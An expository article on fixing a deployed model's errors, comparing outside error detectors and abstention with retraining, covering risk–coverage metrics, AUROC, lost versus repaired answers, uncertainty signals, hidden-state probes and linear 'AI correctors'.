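# Error Detectors and Abstention Compared with Retraining as Fixes for a Deployed Model's Errors

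## What are the two ways to fix a deployed model's errors?

A deployed model is a machine-learning system in everyday use, such as a classifier that sorts photographs or a language model that answers questions from the public. Every such model gets some answers wrong, and there are two ways to fix this. The operator can leave the model alone and add something outside it that catches likely errors before they reach anyone, or change the model so that it makes fewer errors.

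The outside fix uses an *error detector*, a component separate from the answering model that scores how likely an answer is to be wrong. Many detectors are *probes*, small and often linear classifiers that engineers train on the model's internal activations or output scores. The simplest use of the score is *abstention*, or withholding the answer. *Selective answering* is abstention by an outside rule that withholds every answer whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that Chow and Hellman were already studying classifiers with a "reject option", which lets them abstain, in 1970.

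The fix inside the model is *retraining*, which here means any change to the model's weights that is meant to fix errors. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model outputs. *Fine-tuning* is retraining that starts from the existing weights instead of from scratch.

Retraining can replace a wrong answer with a right one, whereas abstention can only withhold the wrong one. But Hendrickx and colleagues describe regions of the input space where the available features do not determine the answer, perhaps because a relevant feature is missing. More training data will not make the model accurate there, and unless somebody supplies the missing information, the model can avoid guessing only by abstaining.

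### Abstention that comes from training

Developers can also use *abstention training*, which fine-tunes a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test several such methods in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. One of them, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning. By default, it gives the model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so abstaining has the higher expected reward whenever an attempt is more likely to be wrong than right.

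Training a model to abstain is a form of retraining, even though to a user it looks much like selective answering, since some questions get "I don't know". The update that makes the model decline some questions also acts on the weights that produce all its other answers, so those answers can change too. Jinyuan Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, sorts abstention methods by whether they modify the answering model and whether they can turn one of its correct answers into a different, substantive answer. Fine-tuning on abstention examples modifies the model and can change correct answers in this way. A rule that freezes the model and only replaces some of its outputs with an abstention does neither.

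The older literature on classifiers makes nearly the same distinction. Hendrickx and colleagues describe three kinds of rejector. The first is a stand-alone filter that works independently of the predictor, and the second uses the predictor's output, typically a confidence score. Engineers can add either kind to an existing model. The third, an "integrated" rejector, makes rejection one more possible output of a single model. The predictor and rejector then affect each other during training, which may improve both. But changing how often an integrated system rejects can mean retraining the whole model, whereas an outside rule needs only a new threshold.

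The two kinds of fix are not perfectly distinct. An operator can add an instruction to the prompt telling a language model to abstain when unsure. This doesn't change the model's weights, but it can change any answer, according to Jinyuan Zhang's classification.

### An example with 1,000 questions

In a hypothetical comparison of the two fixes, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A detector withholds 150 of its answers, of which 120 were wrong and 30 right. Fine-tuning the original model instead corrects 90 of the errors but makes 40 of the right answers wrong.

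| | Original model | With the detector | After the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 800 | 770 | 850 |
| Wrong answers given | 200 | 80 | 150 |
| Answers withheld | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Coverage | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Risk | 20% | 9.4% | 15% |
| Previously right answers lost | – | 30 | 40 |
| Previously wrong answers repaired | – | 0 | 90 |

Zhang and colleagues compare abstention methods using a calculation that applies to both columns. The remaining errors equal the initial errors, minus the net number of corrections, minus the wrong answers withheld. This leaves 200 − 0 − 120 = 80 errors with the detector and 200 − (90 − 40) − 0 = 150 with the fine-tune. Abstention training can change both the net number of corrections and the number of wrong answers withheld, which makes its results harder to interpret. A drop in errors may come from better answers, well-chosen abstentions,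 or both.

### Coverage and risk

*Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers, and *risk* is the share of given answers that are wrong. If $A$ is the set of answered questions out of $N$, and $e_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ is wrong and 0 when it is right, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A|}{N}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} e_i .$$

In the example, the detector lets 850 answers through, and 80 of them are wrong, which gives the risk of 9.4%. Risk is measured only over the answers the system gives, so a system can reach a very low risk by withholding almost every answer.

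Lowering the threshold lets more answers through, usually at a higher error rate, so risk and coverage should be reported together. Plotting risk at every level of coverage gives the *risk–coverage curve*. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) treat this curve as a full description of the performance of a classifier that can abstain. They also look for a rule that answers as many inputs as possible while keeping risk, with high probability, within the limit the application can tolerate.

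In the example, withholding 150 answers at random would leave the expected risk at 20%, because it would remove right and wrong answers in proportion. A perfect detector would withhold 150 wrong answers, leaving 50 errors in 850 answers, or 5.9%. The hypothetical detector, at 9.4%, is much closer to perfect than to random. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

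An abstention-trained model usually supplies a single point rather than a curve, because its rate of answering is fixed once training ends. Comparing it with a selective system therefore requires *matched coverage*, which means setting the selective system's threshold so that both answer the same share of questions, then comparing their risks. Zhang and colleagues show the problem with comparing models at different coverage. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first gets 4.95% right and 0.05% wrong, and the second gets 72% right and 8% wrong. Neither the right-answer rates nor the wrong-answer rates show which model chooses its abstentions better, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

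Comparing the 9.4% and 15% in the 1,000-question table would be the same mistake, because they are risks at different coverages. If a detector withheld 150 of the fine-tuned model's answers, the risk on the rest could be anywhere from zero, if all 150 were errors, to 17.6%, if none were, and the table doesn't show how many would be.

### AUROC

A threshold is a choice about deployment, and researchers often want to judge a detector's scores before anyone makes that choice. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer, with half credit for ties:

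$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{error}} > s_{\text{correct}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{error}} = s_{\text{correct}}).$$

A detector that ranks examples at random has an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.5, and one that separates errors perfectly has an AUROC of 1. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used AUROC to test whether a trained classifier's errors on new examples are predictable. Their baseline score was the classifier's highest class probability.

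In the example, the detector flags 120 of 200 errors (60%) and 30 of 800 correct answers (3.75%). If it produced only that yes-or-no flag, its AUROC would be 0.78. The usefulness of a flag also depends on how common errors are, which AUROC does not reflect. With the same two rates on a model that was right 950 times in 1,000, the detector would flag 30 errors and about 36 correct answers. Its AUROC would still be 0.78, but more than half of the abstentions would be on correct answers.

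### Lost and repaired answers

Coverage and risk describe a system at one moment. An operator who changes a working system also needs to know which answers changed, which requires comparing the two versions question by question. A *lost answer* is one the earlier system got right but the changed system gets wrong or declines to give. A *repaired answer* is one the earlier system got wrong but the changed system gets right.

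In *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of image classifiers at Amazon, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call it a "negative flip" when a new version of a model gets wrong something the old version got right, and a "positive flip" when the reverse happens. Their motivating example is a photo-sorting program whose new version makes fewer mistakes on average but mislabels some old photographs that the previous version labeled correctly. Users experience each of these new errors as a step backward, and software built on the earlier outputs may break. For language models, Harmon and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count a change from correct to incorrect as forgetting and the reverse as "backward transfer".

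Over a fixed set of questions, the two counts determine the change in accuracy:

$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{repaired} - \text{lost}}{N}.$$

For the fine-tune this is (90 − 40)/1,000, a gain of five percentage points. You can't work out the number of losses from the gain alone. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, there could be anywhere from 0 to 150 losses, because the fine-tuned model makes 150 errors and any of them could be on a question the original model got right. Even if accuracy stayed at 80%, there could be 90 repairs and 90 losses, and users would lose more than a tenth of the correct answers they had been getting.

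Retraining can introduce almost as many errors as it fixes. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on medical exam questions and then tested it on four unrelated tasks. Average accuracy on those tasks rose by only 0.05 percentage points, because 3.56% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% changed from wrong to right. Training the same design again from scratch can also change which errors a model makes. Yan and colleagues compared two image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images.

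Cho and colleagues caution that when a model no longer gives an answer it gave before an update, this does not by itself show that the underlying knowledge is gone. A language model that samples its words at random can also give a different answer on a second run without any update. Studies can remove that source of noise by having each version always choose its most probable next word.

### Two denominators for the loss rate

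Published loss rates are not always comparable, because authors divide the number of lost answers by different totals but call each result the "negative flip rate". Yan and colleagues divide by all test samples, and Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) carried that convention over to language-processing models in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide only by the answers that the old model got right.

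In the 1,000-question example, the fine-tune's 40 losses are 4% of all questions and 5% of the 800 that the old model got right. The second rate equals the first divided by the old model's accuracy, so the gap between them grows as the old model gets weaker. Sheng and Lu measured an update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. The old model got 951 of 3,000 questions right, and the new one got 277 of those wrong. That is a loss rate of 29.1% among the questions the old model got right, which is the rate Sheng and Lu use, and 9.2% among all questions. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which implies that the new model also corrected about 260 of the old model's errors.

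Dividing losses by all samples puts them on the same scale as accuracy, so repairs minus losses gives the net change in accuracy. Dividing by the number of answers the old model got right estimates the chance that a correct answer somebody relied on is now wrong. Cho and colleagues report the complement as "Retention". *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), which studies how teaching a model new facts disrupts related ones, also counts only facts that the model had right beforehand.

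Some papers adjust the rate further, because a model that makes few errors cannot have lost many correct answers. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the loss rate over all samples by the new model's error rate. This gives the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make, which is 40 of 150, or 27%, in the example.

### Why the example has no winner yet

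The detector leaves fewer wrong answers than the fine-tune (80 against 150) but also gives fewer right ones (770 against 850). Which system scores higher depends on how the metric counts abstentions. Zhang and colleagues point out that accuracy over all questions counts an abstention as a wrong answer, and the fine-tune does better on that metric, 85% to 77%. The share of all questions answered wrongly counts an abstention as if it were a right answer, and the detector does better, 8% to 15%. Subtracting that share from accuracy values an abstention halfway between a right answer and a wrong one, and the scores are then almost equal, at 70 points for the fine-tune and 69 for the detector.

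The detector's 30 lost answers are visible gaps, which a person or another system might fill. The fine-tune replaces 40 right answers with wrong ones, and nothing marks them as errors. The choice between the two results depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with an abstention in the given application.

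## How does a detector predict that an answer is wrong?

A real detector, unlike the hypothetical one in the 1,000-question example, has to compute its score from something that differs between right and wrong answers. It may use the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, the model's reply when asked whether its answer is right, the agreement between repeated attempts, or the activations inside the model. Some detectors use only the text of the question. An operator can swap one signal for another without changing the rest of the system, and Zhang and colleagues' method accepts any outside estimator that gives a question and its answer a confidence score. The signals differ in what they need at run time.

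| Signal | Extra work at run time | Access to the model | Labeled answers for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, mean log-probability | None | Output probabilities | No |
| P(True) | One short query | Output probabilities | No |
| Stated confidence | One short query | Text only | No |
| Semantic entropy | Several more answers and a model to group them | Text only, in its simplest form | No |
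| Probe on hidden states | A small calculation | Activations | Yes |
| Question-only probe | A small calculation, possible before the model answers | Activations | Yes |
| Outside predictor | A separate, usually smaller model | None | Yes |

### Token probabilities

The cheapest signals are numbers that the model computes anyway. A classifier's last layer produces a raw score, or *logit*, for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The *maximum softmax probability* is the largest of them, and it is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested in 2016. A language model makes the same calculation each time it adds a token (a word or part of a word), so an answer of $T$ tokens comes with $T$ probabilities. The usual summary is the mean log-probability,

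$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a_t \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the question and $a_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the mean is −0.34. Without the division by $T$, long answers would look doubtful just because they are long. Many papers report *perplexity* instead, which is $e$ raised to minus this number (here 1.41) and puts the answers in the same order of suspicion.

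Other detectors use the entropy of the model's whole distribution at each token, $h_t = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, which is high when many different tokens are plausible. An average over the answer can hide one very uncertain token, such as the year in an otherwise routine sentence. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, therefore combine the mean entropy $\bar h$ with the maximum:

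$$\text{score} = \sqrt{F(\bar h)\cdot F(h_{\max})}.$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of tokens in known good answers whose entropy is at most $x$. A score near 1 means that the answer's average and maximum token entropy are both unusually high compared with tokens in good answers.

A token's probability is not the probability that the answer is true. Perplexity also depends on wording, length and how the model splits text into tokens (*CHORD*, 2026), and a fluent wrong answer can have high token probabilities (*STEP*, 2026).

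Much of the signal also comes from the difficulty of the question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares several attempts at the same questions. For Qwen3-8B, a certainty score based on the gaps between token logits had an AUROC of 0.87 over all answers, but it ranked a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question only 63% of the time. The overall AUROC matters more for selective answering, because withholding answers to hard questions reduces risk, while the 63% figure matters when choosing the better of two candidate answers.

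### Asking the model

Kadavath and colleagues introduced *P(True)* in 2022. The operator shows the model a question with its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is right, and reads the probability of each possible reply instead of the reply itself. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses a yes-or-no version for medical questions:

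$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{Yes}}}{p_{\text{Yes}} + p_{\text{No}}}.$$

If the model puts a probability of 0.6 on "Yes" and 0.2 on "No", with the rest on other tokens, P(True) is 0.75. If a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the operator can instead ask the model to write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which researchers call *verbalized confidence*.

P(True) has a mixed record. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) tested it in six settings on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and found AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.73. On the very small Llama-3.2-1B, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.52 on one benchmark and 0.48 on another.

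Stated confidence often does little better. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) asked six open models how likely they were to answer each question in the TriviaQA benchmark correctly, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.64. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini for its confidence on 50 competition mathematics problems. Only three replies contained a usable number, and those averaged 92%, although the model got almost none of the 50 problems right.

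Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested such self-assessments by asking a model 20 times whether it could solve each problem and using the share of yes replies as a score. Across seven pairings of a model with a benchmark, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. In six of the seven, the average of single replies from all the models in the study predicted the model's success better than its own 20 replies did. The replies therefore seem to depend mostly on how hard a question looks to language models in general, and little on anything specific to the model being asked.

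Newer models do better on at least one practical task. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tests a baseline called "judge self-confidence" on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The baseline's AUROC was 0.80 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.79 for Qwen3.5 397B and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Semantic entropy

When a model is guessing, it often guesses differently on each attempt. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures this disagreement while ignoring differences of wording. The detector samples several answers to the same question and sorts them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, a test called bidirectional entailment in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025). A second language model usually makes that judgment. The detector then computes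 the entropy over the groups,

$$SE = -\sum_i p(C_i)\log p(C_i),$$

where $p(C_i)$ is, in the simplest version, the share of answers in group $C_i$.

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Then

$$SE = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.$$

If all ten answers meant Canberra, the result would be 0, even if the model phrased each one differently. The grouping matters because entropy over the exact wordings could be as high as $\ln 10 = 2.30$ in both cases.

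The result would also be 0 if all ten answers meant Sydney. Repeated errors like this are common. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, had three models answer 4,000 questions about lesser-known facts, then sampled five more answers to each. Among the wrong answers for which all five extra samples were also wrong, Llama-3.1-8B repeated 259 in at least four samples and 180 in at most two. The counts were 576 and 328 for Gemma-3-12B, and 83 and 123 for Qwen3.5-9B. Semantic entropy would rate most of the frequently repeated errors as safe.

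The extra samples also don't reliably improve the ranking. Villani and colleagues ran 17 detectors on the same answers from ten models on eight question-answering datasets. For GPT-4o-mini, plain perplexity outperformed semantic entropy on all eight, scoring 0.75 against 0.60 on the reading-comprehension set SQuAD, for example. For Llama-3-8B, it did better on five of the eight. Their own one-pass score was statistically level with the best methods that sample repeatedly. They tested it on the same 500 answers per experiment that they had used to build $F$, which may inflate its results. This doesn't affect perplexity or semantic entropy, because neither needs fitting.

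The methods rank differently in other comparisons. In *Semantic Token Clustering*, semantic entropy beat length-normalized entropy in all six settings on Natural Questions but lost to it in all six on another dataset. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), a simple count of shared word sequences scored 0.84 on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.69 for semantic entropy. But that model got only 12 of 200 questions right, and the confidence intervals overlap.

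### How engineers build a probe

The signals so far are formulas chosen in advance. A probe instead learns from examples what the model's activations look like before or during a wrong answer. Each token's activations at a layer are a list of several thousand numbers, often called the *hidden state*.

Engineers first run the model on questions with known answers, saving the model's answers and the hidden states from one or more layers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did this for 60,000 TriviaQA questions, saving the state at the last token of each question. Other probes use the state at the end of the answer, or combine the states from all of the answer's tokens.

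The next step is to label each answer right or wrong. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o compare each answer with the reference. They rejected simple text matching because a right answer may use different words from the reference, and a wrong one may mention the right answer in its reasoning. The choice of grader can affect both a detector's training and its measured quality, so *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports separate AUROCs for labels based on word overlap and labels from a language model.

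The engineers then fit a classifier to the hidden states. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used one of the simplest. They averaged the hidden states $h$ for right answers to get $\mu_{\text{true}}$, did the same for wrong answers to get $\mu_{\text{false}}$, and took the difference $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$. A new question's score is its position along this direction, measured from the midpoint $\mu$ of the two averages:

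$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

A positive score means that the state lies on the side of the right answers. About 160 labeled questions were enough for a robust probe, and 2,560 matched the result from all 48,540 training questions. Bhatnagar and colleagues used small neural networks with 3 to 37 million parameters, which can also pick up patterns that don't lie along a single direction.

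In both studies, detectors worked better on the middle layers than on the early ones, and Bhatnagar and colleagues found the middle layers better than the last layer too. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose their layer using 10,000 questions that they then excluded from their tests. Bhatnagar and colleagues reported results from the best-performing layer for each combination of model and dataset, so their main figures probably overstate performance somewhat.

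The last step is to choose a threshold on held-out data, meaning questions that played no part in fitting the probe. A probe usually fits its training examples too well, so a threshold chosen on them would look better than it performs on new questions. Jinyuan Zhang, for example, used 2,406 held-out questions to find the strictest threshold that would keep lost answers to at most 0.5% of the questions, or 12. The chosen threshold lost 11 answers on those questions and 8 on 5,626 new ones, or 0.14%. An operator who cares more about errors than about lost answers could use the same data to find the threshold that lowers risk to a chosen level.

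### What hidden states add to the visible text

Bhatnagar and colleagues compared their probes with semantic entropy for three models on four datasets. A probe that used the answer's hidden states had the higher AUROC in all 12 combinations, ranging from 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.81 for semantic entropy.

The text of an answer also contains clues that it is wrong, such as hedging or backtracking, so a probe's success doesn't show that detecting errors requires access to the model's internals. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a text-only classifier on long mathematical solutions by two Qwen3 models. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. The classifier, which used only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the solution backtracked,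 reached 0.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The difference was statistically clear but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding that a probe used information in the hidden states.

The gap can be wider early in an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied probes to the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet reached a conclusion. Probes on the hidden states predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.64 for a word-frequency classifier and 0.52 for log-probabilities. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the 0.12 advantage over the word-frequency classifier is uncertain (95% interval 0.03 to 0.21).

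### Predicting from the question alone

A question-only probe uses the hidden state after the model has processed the question but before it writes anything, so the operator can redirect a risky question without waiting for an answer. Because the probe gives every possible answer to a question the same score, it can estimate only how likely the model is to answer that question correctly.

The question alone is often enough for a useful ranking. Bhatnagar and colleagues' question-only probes beat semantic entropy in 11 of their 12 combinations, although the answer probes did better still in all 12. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.88, whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, so the probe was not merely detecting that longer tasks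 are harder.

An outside predictor never uses the answering model at run time. Engineers record which questions the model gets right, then train a separate classifier to predict this from the question's text. *Abstention is all you need* (2025) proposes such a system for selective answering, mainly to avoid running a large model on questions it will fail. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built one they call an "assessor", which uses a numerical summary of the question from an OpenAI embedding model. On TriviaQA questions like those in its training data, the assessor beat the question-only probe for five of the six models, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85 against 0.73 to 0.83. Much of what these probes detect on familiar data must therefore be in the question itself. The probe did better on most other kinds of question, where the assessor lost more of its accuracy.

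With less training data and cruder features, the text of the question only weakly predicts whether the answer is wrong. Moran and Whiting's question-text classifiers had AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.66.

Some outside detectors use the answer, but only its text. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mark the wrong tokens in mathematical solutions by GPT-4o-mini. They measured the overlap with reference markings as an F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms. Their smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 64 out of 100 on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 55 for QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model about 50 times larger. These scores can't be compared with AUROCs because F1 depends on a threshold and on how common errors are.

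### AUROC on familiar questions

Several of these studies used TriviaQA, so it is the best dataset for comparing their results. The probes and assessors in the table were trained on other TriviaQA questions.

| Model and study | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Stated confidence | Question-only probe | Answer probe | Outside predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Villani and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.56 | – | – | – | – |
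| Llama-3-8B, Villani and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.70 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemma-3-4B, Bhatnagar and colleagues | – | 0.76 | – | 0.84 | 0.89 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bhatnagar and colleagues | – | 0.78 | – | 0.87 | 0.94 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | – | – | 0.64 | 0.76 | – | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | – | – | 0.58 | 0.83 | – | 0.76 |

Scores can safely be compared within a row but not between rows, because the studies used different classifiers, prompts, grading methods and ways of choosing layers. Two rows cover the same model and dataset, yet the question-only probe scores 0.87 in one and 0.76 in the other. A gap that large between two detectors in separate papers could come entirely from such choices.

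In the rows where a study tested both kinds, trained detectors do clearly better than perplexity, semantic entropy or stated confidence. They have the advantage of training on labeled examples from the same dataset. The probes all come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, because a probe needs the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their best models usually don't provide.

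### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Some questions have no correct answer because they rest on a false premise, refer to something missing from a picture, or leave out the right option in a multiple-choice list. Any attempt to answer one of these is an error. A detector can identify such questions accurately and still miss other errors, because it isn't designed to catch wrong answers to questions that do have a correct answer. Those may be most of the wrong answers in ordinary use.

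The two kinds of detector can be built in almost the same way, and only the labels determine whether a probe learns to predict unanswerable questions or wrong answers. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) subtracts one average hidden state from another, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues do, but it averages over unanswerable and answerable questions instead of wrong and right answers.

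Zhang's results show how much a comparison of detectors depends on what they are meant to detect. The task was to choose "none of the above" for image questions with no valid answer, which the model did 55% of the time without a detector. Zhang set every detector's threshold with the same 0.5% limit on lost answers. The maximum softmax probability raised the rate to 59%, and two probes trained on answerable and unanswerable questions raised it to 74% and 75%. Six other configurations, some using scorers designed to predict whether an answer is correct, reached 57% to 67%. This is good evidence for using a probe to find unanswerable questions, but it doesn't show that the same probe would find more wrong answers to ordinary questions.

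Other studies use labels that mix different targets, such as wrong answers and abstentions. Sadeghi and Becker trained a probe to separate questions with at least one correct answer in six attempts from questions with none. The models could reply "I don't know", and those replies made up 82% of the group with no correct answers for Llama, 92% for Qwen and 68% for Gemma. The researchers note that the groups therefore differed mainly in whether the model would decline the question or get it right. With abstentions included, the probe predicted better than the entropy of the first answer token for all three models. When abstentions were excluded and the task was to find wrong answers that another attempt would have corrected, it did better for only two.

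A probe can also learn to recognize errors without predicting whether the model's answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers inserted mistakes into chains of reasoning. Probes detected the insertions with AUROCs above 0.98, but at the same layers they did no better than chance (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting whether the model's own final answer would suffer. The results in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) should be read with similar caution. Simple probes had AUROCs above 0.85 on three benchmarks of true and false statements, but they judged texts that came with the benchmarks rather than answers the model had just produced.

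Even a label that records only whether the model's own answer was wrong combines different kinds of failure. Subhnil and colleagues restarted failed solutions from many intermediate points to see whether the model could still have recovered. With a cutoff of 0.5, their probe for the 8-billion-parameter model missed 47% of the wrong solutions that stayed recoverable throughout, and 81% of those that a single step had made unrecoverable. An operator who plans to let the model try again needs to know which kind of error the detector catches, and the probe's overall AUROC of 0.81 does not show this.

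## Why can an added veto leave existing skills intact?

Every practical detector flags some right answers, so acting on its score risks losing answers that users already rely on. Alexander Gorban, Ivan Tyukin and their colleagues have worked on this problem since 2016. They design "AI correctors", small devices that engineers attach to a finished system. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) lists four requirements for an ideal corrector. It should be simple and quick to train, without the repeated passes through the data that neural networks need. It should not damage the system's skills in situations where the system already works, and it should allow engineers to correct new mistakes without destroying earlier fixes.

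A corrector consists of a classifier, which uses the system's inputs, internal signals or outputs to separate risky situations from normal ones, and a new decision for the risky situations. The simplest decision is a *veto*, which withholds the answer without replacing it. All other answers pass through unchanged, so the corrector meets the second requirement as long as its classifier does not flag right answers.

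Stacking correctors meets the fourth requirement. Engineers treat the system and its first corrector as a new system and attach a second corrector to it. If both are vetoes, the second cannot release an error that the first has caught. But twenty vetoes that each withhold 0.1% of the right answers could together withhold 2%. Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021) point out in *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* that the operator can also undo all the corrections, because the original system remains inside the corrected one. They contrast this with retraining, which needs all the training data to preserve old skills and even then doesn't guarantee that they survive.

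### How one linear rule can isolate an error

The classifier in a corrector can be a single linear rule, which multiplies each coordinate of a case by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The rule forms a flat boundary with flagged cases on one side. In two dimensions, a straight line cannot separate a point in the middle of a cluster from all the points around it. But in a space with many dimensions, almost every point is at the edge of the cluster, where a flat boundary can separate it from the others.

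Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, give a short proof for points spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. Shrinking the radius of an $n$-dimensional ball to $r$ multiplies its volume by $r^n$. With $n = 50$ and $r = 0.8$, the inner ball holds only 0.0014% of the volume, so a randomly placed error almost certainly lies outside it. Now put a flat boundary at a distance of 0.8 from the center, at right angles to the line from the center to the error. The error lies in the cap beyond the boundary. That cap fits inside half of a ball of radius $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$, so it holds at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.6^{50}$ of the volume, or about four parts in a trillion. For $M$ points in total, the probability that the boundary separates a given one from all the others is at least

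$$1 - r^n - \tfrac{1}{2}(M-1)(1-r^2)^{n/2}.$$

For a billion points in 50 dimensions, this is about 0.996 (Gorban, Burton and colleagues, 2016, *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*).

The calculation also applies to correct cases that nobody has collected yet. If they come from the same even distribution, each has at most a four-in-a-trillion chance of landing in the cap, so the rule would do very little harm. But a new error from that distribution would be just as unlikely to land there, so the rule can catch new errors only if they resemble the old one.

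Real data spread further in some directions than in others, so the researchers usually compute the weights with Fisher's linear discriminant:

$$w = (\Sigma_{\text{correct}} + \Sigma_{\text{error}})^{-1}(\mu_{\text{error}} - \mu_{\text{correct}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of each group and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, which records how widely the group spreads in each direction. The first factor gives less weight to directions in which cases vary a lot within a group. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' difference-of-averages probe uses only the second factor. The formula needs averages, covariances and one matrix inversion, with no iterative search, so it meets the requirement of quick learning.

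### What the data must look like

The 2016 paper also includes a numerical check of how many dimensions are enough. Gorban and colleagues drew 10,000 random points at a time and counted how many of them a simple linear rule could separate from all the rest. The medians over 50 repetitions were:

| Dimensions | Points spread evenly in a cube | Normally distributed points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.1% |
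| 5 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 27% | 16% |
| 20 | 95% | 77% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 98% |

The proven guarantees are weaker than the experimental results. *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2018) derives a bound for data whose coordinates are independent and limited in range. For 10,000 points in a cube, at the setting plotted in the paper, the guaranteed probability of separation reaches 99% only at about 520 dimensions.

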